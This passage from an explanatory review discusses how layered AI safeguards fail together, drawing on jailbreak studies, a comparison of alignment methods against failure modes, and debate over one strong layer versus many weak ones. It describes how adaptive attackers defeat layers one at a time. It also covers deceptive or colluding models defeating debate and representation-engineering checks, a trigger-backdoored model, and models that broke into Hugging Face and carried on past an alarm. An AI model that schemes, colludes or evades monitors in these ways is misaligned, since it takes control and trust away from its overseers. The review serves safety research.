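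These studies seem to conflict with Eckhardt and Lee about difficulty because Kohli measured it differently. Kohli attributes only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on this task to difficult items, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. For Eckhardt and Lee, a case is difficult if the programs themselves tend to get it wrong, so something obvious to people can still be difficult if all the models learned the same misconception. Yang's attempt to separate difficulty from other sources of correlation gave shares between 32 and 62 percent, depending on the scoring and on which other safeguards were used to measure difficulty.

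### Seven safeguards in one system

A developer ultimately needs to know how the assembled system performs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that the question of whether safeguards fail together can mean three different things:

- whether the same harmful requests succeed when someone attacks each safeguard separately;
- whether two safeguards miss exactly the same prompt;
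- how often an attack on the whole system succeeds.

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. These included text filters, detectors that monitor the network's internal activity, and a guard model (a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers). They then did the same with Llama 2, also from 2023.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards separately and found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything. They also attacked the bare model several times, and the results of any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, and the baseline itself varied by 0.09 from run to run. The correlations were real, but the experiment does not show that they came from anything two particular safeguards had in common.

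Much of the correlation arose because the model complied with some requests readily and with others hardly ever. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the model without defenses reduced the average correlation by 71 percent. On Llama 2, the same adjustment reduced it by only 34 percent, so how much request difficulty matters depends on the model being protected.

Giving every safeguard the same prompts produced a more misleading number, a correlation of exactly 1 between two safeguards. Neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. Testing the bare model on the same prompts made this obvious, but the correlation alone looks like a perfectly shared blind spot.

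Attacks on the whole system succeeded more often than the separate tests implied. Tested separately, the six safeguards other than the guard model all failed on the same 47.3 percent of requests, but attacks on the six together succeeded 57.3 percent of the time. The best of the six allowed 64.7 percent by itself, so adding the other five lowered the rate by only 7.4 percentage points. The guard model allowed 3 percent in these tests but 19 percent against a different automated attack, so even a single layer's miss rate holds only for the kind of attack used to measure it.

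### False refusals add up

Each extra layer can also block harmless requests. If ten layers each refuse 2 percent of harmless requests independently, the system refuses about 18 percent of them. Correlation helps here, because if all ten layers refuse the same 2 percent, the system refuses only that 2 percent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 of them with no safeguards. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, at least one refused 60 of the requests. If the refusals had been independent, that total would have been 81, so they overlapped more than chance would predict. But with all the safeguards running together, the system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the model's input instead of just blocking it, and together they caused refusals that neither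 caused alone.

The system refused 398 of 400 prompts in a second harmless set. Both sets contain requests that a safeguard could easily mistake for harmful ones, so the refusal rate in everyday use would be lower. One internal detector blocked about 2 percent of a general collection of instructions and 26 percent of the harmless counterparts.

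## Shared weaknesses and opponents who look for them

Testers can measure how often two existing filters fail together, but not yet whether today's alignment methods would all fail on much more capable models. Dung and Mai therefore addressed that question by argument, in a paper that appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in conference proceedings in July 2026.

Their central concept is the failure mode, a condition in which a safeguard has a non-negligible chance of failing. If two methods share a failure mode, the second may add little protection when the first fails.

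### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compare these methods:

- *RLHF* trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.
- *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) replaces some or all of those people with a model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalization* trains a strong model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the student will outdo the teacher.
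- *Debate* has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

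The failure modes are:

- *Cost*: the method costs so much, usually in lost performance, that developers won't use it.
- *Capability*: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception*: models start pretending early in training to share their developers' goals.
- *Collusion*: AIs that should check each other cooperate to undermine the safeguard.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
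- *Evaluation*: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- *Generalization*: a model learns to behave well in training but behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the method prone to the failure mode, and a question mark means they are unsure.

| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
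|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

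RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are cheap enough to use now, but they share five failure modes. According to Dung and Mai, this is because developers apply all three to a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and all three rely on a supervisor that can tell good work from bad. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that methods added to RLHF might share its failures. As some experimental support, Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of a model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, further training on good answers and adversarial training together failed to remove the behavior.

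Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Yang's rule layer is a small example, since it missed more cases than most of the AI judges but caught different ones.

### Debate combined with representation engineering

Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes in the table, but both are expensive, and Dung and Mai doubt that companies in a race would pay for them. They suggest that publicly funded projects might. For companies, they favor combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers weaknesses of the other. Debate could expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering is not prone to four of debate's failure modes: capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and evaluation.

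It is unclear whether alignment training generalizes as intended. A model that learned honesty in debates might not stay honest elsewhere, and training based on representation engineering might teach a model to hide its deception better. Dung and Mai think only one of the seven methods, Scientist AI, avoids this problem, because it does not rely on alignment training.

The pair can also fail when two conditions hold at once, which the table does not show because it treats each condition separately. If models are both deceptive and willing to collude, debate fails because the two debaters cooperate, and representation engineering fails because the models hide what they are doing. These conditions could easily occur together, since a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals has a reason to help another such model.

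Cost also combines differently from the other failure modes, because a developer who uses both methods has to pay for both. Cheap representation engineering therefore doesn't make debate affordable. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate, and they say that combining it with standard training needs much more research.

### How far to trust the table

The table's entries are Dung and Mai's own judgments, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries also conflict with the paper's text. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. This mismatch appears in both the preprint and the published version. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two and looks much less attractive.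 The text also counts capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there.

A "yes" also doesn't show how often a method would fail under that condition, which could be in 2 percent of cases or in 90 percent. Two methods that share a condition might also fail in different cases. The table therefore can't provide the correlation used in the joint-failure formula.

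The larger limitation is that Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, evaluations and governance, which they expect to be useful parts of a defense in depth because these work so differently. The table covers only alignment, one of the four layers that OpenAI described in November 2026. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all adjust the same weights, so they would form a single layer even if their failure modes were quite different. The overlap in their failure modes is a good reason to worry about that layer, but it doesn't show how much protection isolation or a filter would add.

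### An opponent who chooses the case

Some readers of the paper raised a more basic objection. In their view, it matters little whether failures are correlated when an intelligent opponent can make unrelated failures happen at the same time. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every safeguard misses some cases.
2. At least one dangerous case gets past all the safeguards, however rare it is.
3. An intelligent opponent does not meet cases at random, but searches for the ones that work and learns from failed attempts.
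4. After finding such a case, the opponent can use it again.

If all four premises are true, safety depends on how hard the search is. Failure rates on ordinary cases say little about that.

The third premise comes from computer security. *AI safety mindset*, a 2017 wiki page by Yudkowsky, describes opponents in that field as people who search creatively for any flaw. In AI safety, the opponent might be a person trying to misuse a model or the model itself. Yudkowsky's point about models applies even if they are not hostile, since a system smarter than its designers may pursue its objective in ways they did not foresee.

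Even independent layers can give much less protection against an opponent who learns from each attempt. Suppose ten independent layers each miss one attempt in ten. An opponent who tries at random and learns nothing needs about ten billion attempts on average to get past them all. An opponent who can see how far each attempt got, and can keep whatever worked, needs about ten attempts per layer, or about a hundred in total. A combination lock has the same weakness if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number.

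Safeguards are less likely to share a weakness if an opponent has to get past them by different means. A person who attacks a chatbot controls the words of the request, and the right words might get past several layers that read text. But no wording changes whether the company has approved that person to use its most sensitive biology features. To get past that check, the person needs a different kind of attack, such as stealing an approved user's account.

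The objection also applies to some studies more than others. It applies to Yang's measurements because nobody had adapted the actions in that test to get past the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed did attack their system as a whole, and found it weaker than separate tests implied. Dung and Mai had already considered an opponent by asking what a deceptive or colluding model could do, but only for one method and one condition at a time.

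### A layered system under attack

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tested layered safeguards with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. The system in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) combined a filter on requests, a model trained to refuse harmful ones and a filter on answers. The researchers then tried to get it to answer questions about weapons of mass destruction. Conventional attacks succeeded 0 percent of the time, but an attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded 71 percent of the time.

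A developer who had run only the conventional attacks could have concluded that the system was nearly perfect. The 0 percent was accurate for those attacks, but it did not measure how the system would do against an adaptive attacker, one who studies the safeguards and changes the attack to fit them.

An attacker still had to give up some effectiveness to get past the filters, since the new attack did worse than the best conventional one on the model without filters. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker would do better against fewer layers, or that a single stronger filter would have stopped the attack.

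The test by McKenzie and colleagues also doesn't show how often commercial products would fail. The models were probably much smaller than the ones companies use, and the filters lacked the extensive training that some companies give theirs. The 71 percent figure also depends on the attacker being able to tell which layer stopped a failed attempt, as some commercial systems allowed at the time. But the researchers favored the defense by letting the filters block 15 percent of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

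In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and said it had worked with both companies to reduce the risks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with most of the leading developers, Davies reported that the testers had broken every frontier model they tried, although this had become much harder.

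### One strong layer or several weak ones

OscarD (2025) argues in the forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that if an opponent can defeat layers one at a time, it might be better to put all resources into a single layer that is very hard to defeat. A sufficiently capable attacker may be able to overcome any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. For example, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a government's hackers, who can use flaws that nobody else knows about. More layers also make the system harder to understand, and the connections between them give an attacker more to exploit.

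In the comments, Chris Leong compares weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, objects that safety engineers do not treat layering as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. They add a second barrier because even an excellent one might fail, and adding it does not justify weakening either. OscarD replies that budgets are limited, so money for a new layer often has to come from an existing one.

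The two sides are partly discussing different decisions. An extra layer cannot make it easier to get past the whole set unless it interferes with the other layers or takes resources from them. When it does take resources, a single stronger layer is clearly better against an opponent who gets feedback from each layer. Such an opponent might need only a hundred attempts to get past ten layers that each miss one attempt in ten, but would still need about ten billion to get past a single layer that misses one in ten billion.

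But nobody knows how to build such a layer for a frontier model, or how to confirm that someone has. Testing can't establish reliability that high, as Butler and Finelli argued about critical software. OscarD would rather have one simple, strong argument that a superintelligent AI is aligned than many vague ones, but admits that strong arguments are rare and that even a good one may contain an unnoticed flaw. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem, so safety will require defense in depth. Until someone can verify that a layer is very strong, a developer whose layer looks very strong still has good reason to put another behind it.

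OscarD also worries that aligning a superintelligent AI seems so hard that researchers may build many smaller defenses instead of attempting it. That is a reasonable concern about how the field divides its effort, but it isn't evidence that the smaller defenses fail.

### Hidden safeguards and alarms

Some supporters of layering reply that an AI would not know every safeguard around it and could not find out without setting off an alarm. They add that some safeguards limit the AI's tools or computing power, which leaves it less able to defeat the others.

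McKenzie and colleagues' study gives a partial test of secrecy. They also developed their attack on one system and used it on another to which they had no direct access. It succeeded 33 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when they could see which layer had blocked an attempt. Secrecy seems to have helped a good deal, but it may be hard to maintain because companies publish descriptions of their safeguards and models learn from public text.

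The argument about alarms is stronger in principle. If the first alarm ends the attempt, an opponent cannot work through the layers one by one, and independent layers again provide most of the protection predicted by multiplying their failure rates. But this requires someone to respond to the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert on 27 June, before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

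That incident is weak evidence about how a complete set of layers would perform. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* explains that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some restrictions on dangerous cyber activity for the test, so one layer was weaker than usual. But the incident does show that models can set off an alarm and carry on. Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI later introduced a monitoring system designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Such an alert could interrupt a long search for weaknesses.

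People who misuse chatbots can often try again after a refusal, so even low failure rates matter. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. In practice they are not, and a company can close an account that keeps trying. A company's ability to notice repeated attempts may therefore matter as much as the failure rate of its filters.

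### Four frontier models compared

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 attacks on four companies' leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers were looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that finding one by random search with their tools would cost an average of $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

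*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in this way for either of the two models that withstood the attacks would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Timm and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to more than a year of work on layered defenses. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the four models differ in many ways besides their layers. Measuring how much the layers contributed would require testing the same model with and without them.

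The result also doesn't address the argument about intelligent opponents, because Timm and colleagues left attacks that adapt to the target's responses for a later version. An expert did choose some of the attacks, using combinations that tend to work. There were half as many of these as random attacks, but they raised the number of universal jailbreaks from 63 to 385 for Grok and from 18 to 231 for Gemini. The expert still found none for Claude or GPT, which is better evidence than random attacks alone would give, but the expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model.

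The comparison also suggests that one company's layers can give only limited protection. Layers within a system help because an attacker has to get past all of them, but someone looking for dangerous help needs only one model to provide it. A person whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, so Anthropic's extra layers mainly prevent harms that Grok 4.5 isn't capable enough to help with.
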